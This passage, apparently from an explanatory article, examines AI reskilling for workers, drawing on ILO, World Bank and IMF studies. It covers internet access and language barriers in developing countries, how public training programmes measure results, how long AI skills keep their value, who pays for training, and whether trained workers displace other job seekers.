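In poorer countries, many workers who could benefit from AI can't get online. People Matters reports that a study by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank found 441.8 million jobs in which AI could help the worker. In 66.9 million of them, about 15 percent, the worker has no internet access. A course in writing prompts would be of little use to these workers until they have a connection.

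Workers in the jobs most vulnerable to automation are often already online, even in low-income countries, according to a summary by eTrade for all. The study it summarizes covers 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's employment, and concludes that disruption in developing economies may arrive before the gains in productivity.

Exposed workers in developing countries may also do different work from people with the same job title elsewhere. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found in skills surveys that these workers perform far fewer of the non-routine analytical tasks that generative AI mainly affects. An accountant who spends the day entering receipts by hand has less use for a course on analyzing accounts with AI than one who already analyzes them. The first accountant may need basic software and a change in duties before AI training would be useful.

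Language is another obstacle. In the IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) found that AI use in developing economies is largely confined to a small group of professionals, and that it spreads less easily in countries where English isn't an official language. Even if a government pays for laptops and an internet connection, its schools could still lack good tools in the local language.

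Simpler tools could reduce how much training people need. Liu reports that speakers at the October meetings promoted "Small AI", meaning cheap, task-specific tools that work in local languages and on basic devices with weak connections. Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, described a farmer in India who can't read but can identify a crop disease by pointing a phone at a leaf. Thailand's finance minister said an assistant built into a payment app helps nearly a million small merchants manage stock and work out profits.

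Officials offered these examples without evidence on incomes. The examples also differ from reskilling as a response to the study's findings, because the farmer and the merchant keep their occupations and don't need an employer to hire them. Any benefit to them would therefore not appear in job postings.

### What large public programs measure

Governments have started training far more people in AI than any of these trials did, but they mostly publish numbers of courses and participants. The British government said in January 2026 that its partnership with technology companies had delivered about a million AI courses since the previous June, and it raised its target to 10 million workers trained by 2030.

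A count of courses taken shows that people want them and that the system can supply them. It counts a person twice if they take two courses, and it doesn't measure pay or hiring. Comparing participants' earnings before and after wouldn't show whether the courses raised their pay, because pay usually rises with time and people often enroll just after a bad year.

A program with more applicants than places could learn much more at little cost by selecting applicants at random and then following all of them in tax records. If it has places for everyone, it could open in some regions a year earlier than in others. The American trials used random selection, and their participants' earnings were available from the records employers file for unemployment insurance.

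### Skills that go out of date

Critics of reskilling argue that specific AI skills won't last. The terms in American postings have already shifted from chatbots toward agents, and workers who learned to write elaborate prompts in 2023 may not need them with newer models. A tool may also change before a government has approved a syllabus, trained the teachers and taught the first class.

How long an AI skill needs to keep its value depends on the cost of the training. If a worker on $60,000 actually gained the $1,200 a year that American postings suggest for AI-using skills, a $300 course would pay for itself in three months, so it would be worthwhile even if the skill lasted only a year. Someone who gave up the same salary for a year to learn AI-building skills, at a premium of 8 percent, would need more than 12 years to earn it back, before counting tuition. Few people can be confident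 that an AI skill will keep its value until the late 2030s. Studying costs less for someone who is already unemployed, because they have no salary to give up.

The usual response is to teach skills that remain useful when the tools change. Jaumotte and colleagues recommend that schools teach cognitive, creative and technical skills that complement AI. For example, an accountant who understands why a balance sheet is wrong can check the work of any model. These skills take years to build, so the advice suits a school system better than a clerk who needs a job within months.

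### Who pays for training

Even employers that value AI skills have a reason to wait for other companies to teach them. A bank that spends $5,000 teaching someone a widely useful skill may lose that person to a competitor that spent nothing on training and can offer higher pay. Katz and colleagues think the resulting shortage of employer training helps explain why programs that teach transferable skills raise earnings so much.

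The problem is smaller for skills tied to one company. An insurer has good reason to teach its staff how to use AI with its own claims records, because that knowledge is worth less elsewhere. Governments would therefore do more good by paying for general skills and leaving the rest to employers. Year Up's internships show that the cost can also be shared, since the companies got six months of work from each intern and a chance to see whom they wanted to keep.

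Employers sometimes protect their investment in training with non-compete agreements, which stop workers from moving to a rival. Jaumotte and colleagues advise restricting these agreements so that skills can spread between firms. Restrictions would help trained workers find better jobs, but they could make employers less willing to train them, which strengthens the case for public funding of training.

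### Too few openings

The most serious objection to training is that it changes who gets a job without creating more jobs. Lee reports that only about 6 percent of firms in the IMF's Asian data ask for AI skills, and a trained applicant can't easily find the firms that use AI but don't ask for those skills. The January study found that growing demand for AI skills hasn't raised total local employment in the United States.

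In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a French program that helped educated young people look for work. The share of job seekers offered help varied at random across 235 areas. People who got help found stable jobs faster, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce. The advantage also faded with time. The program didn't provide training, but newly trained applicants could displace others in the same way if employers don't add positions.

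Training is more likely to add jobs if it fills vacancies that would otherwise stay open, or if better-skilled workers help firms to grow. It can also help people who stay in their current jobs. An accountant who learns to use AI may keep a job they would otherwise have lost, or do it better, without competing for an opening.

Jaumotte and colleagues accept that training isn't enough. Besides lifelong learning and better schools, they recommend:

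- affordable housing, remote work and help with job searches, so that workers can reach openings in other places and occupations
- competition policy that stops a few large companies from collecting most of the scarce talent
- stronger unemployment insurance for people who take a long time to find work or never return to it

The study also proposes career guidance, apprenticeships and internships for young people. A course can teach a beginner to use AI, but it can't provide the experience that employers in occupations exposed to AI seem to value. An apprenticeship provides that experience, but only if an employer has a place to offer.
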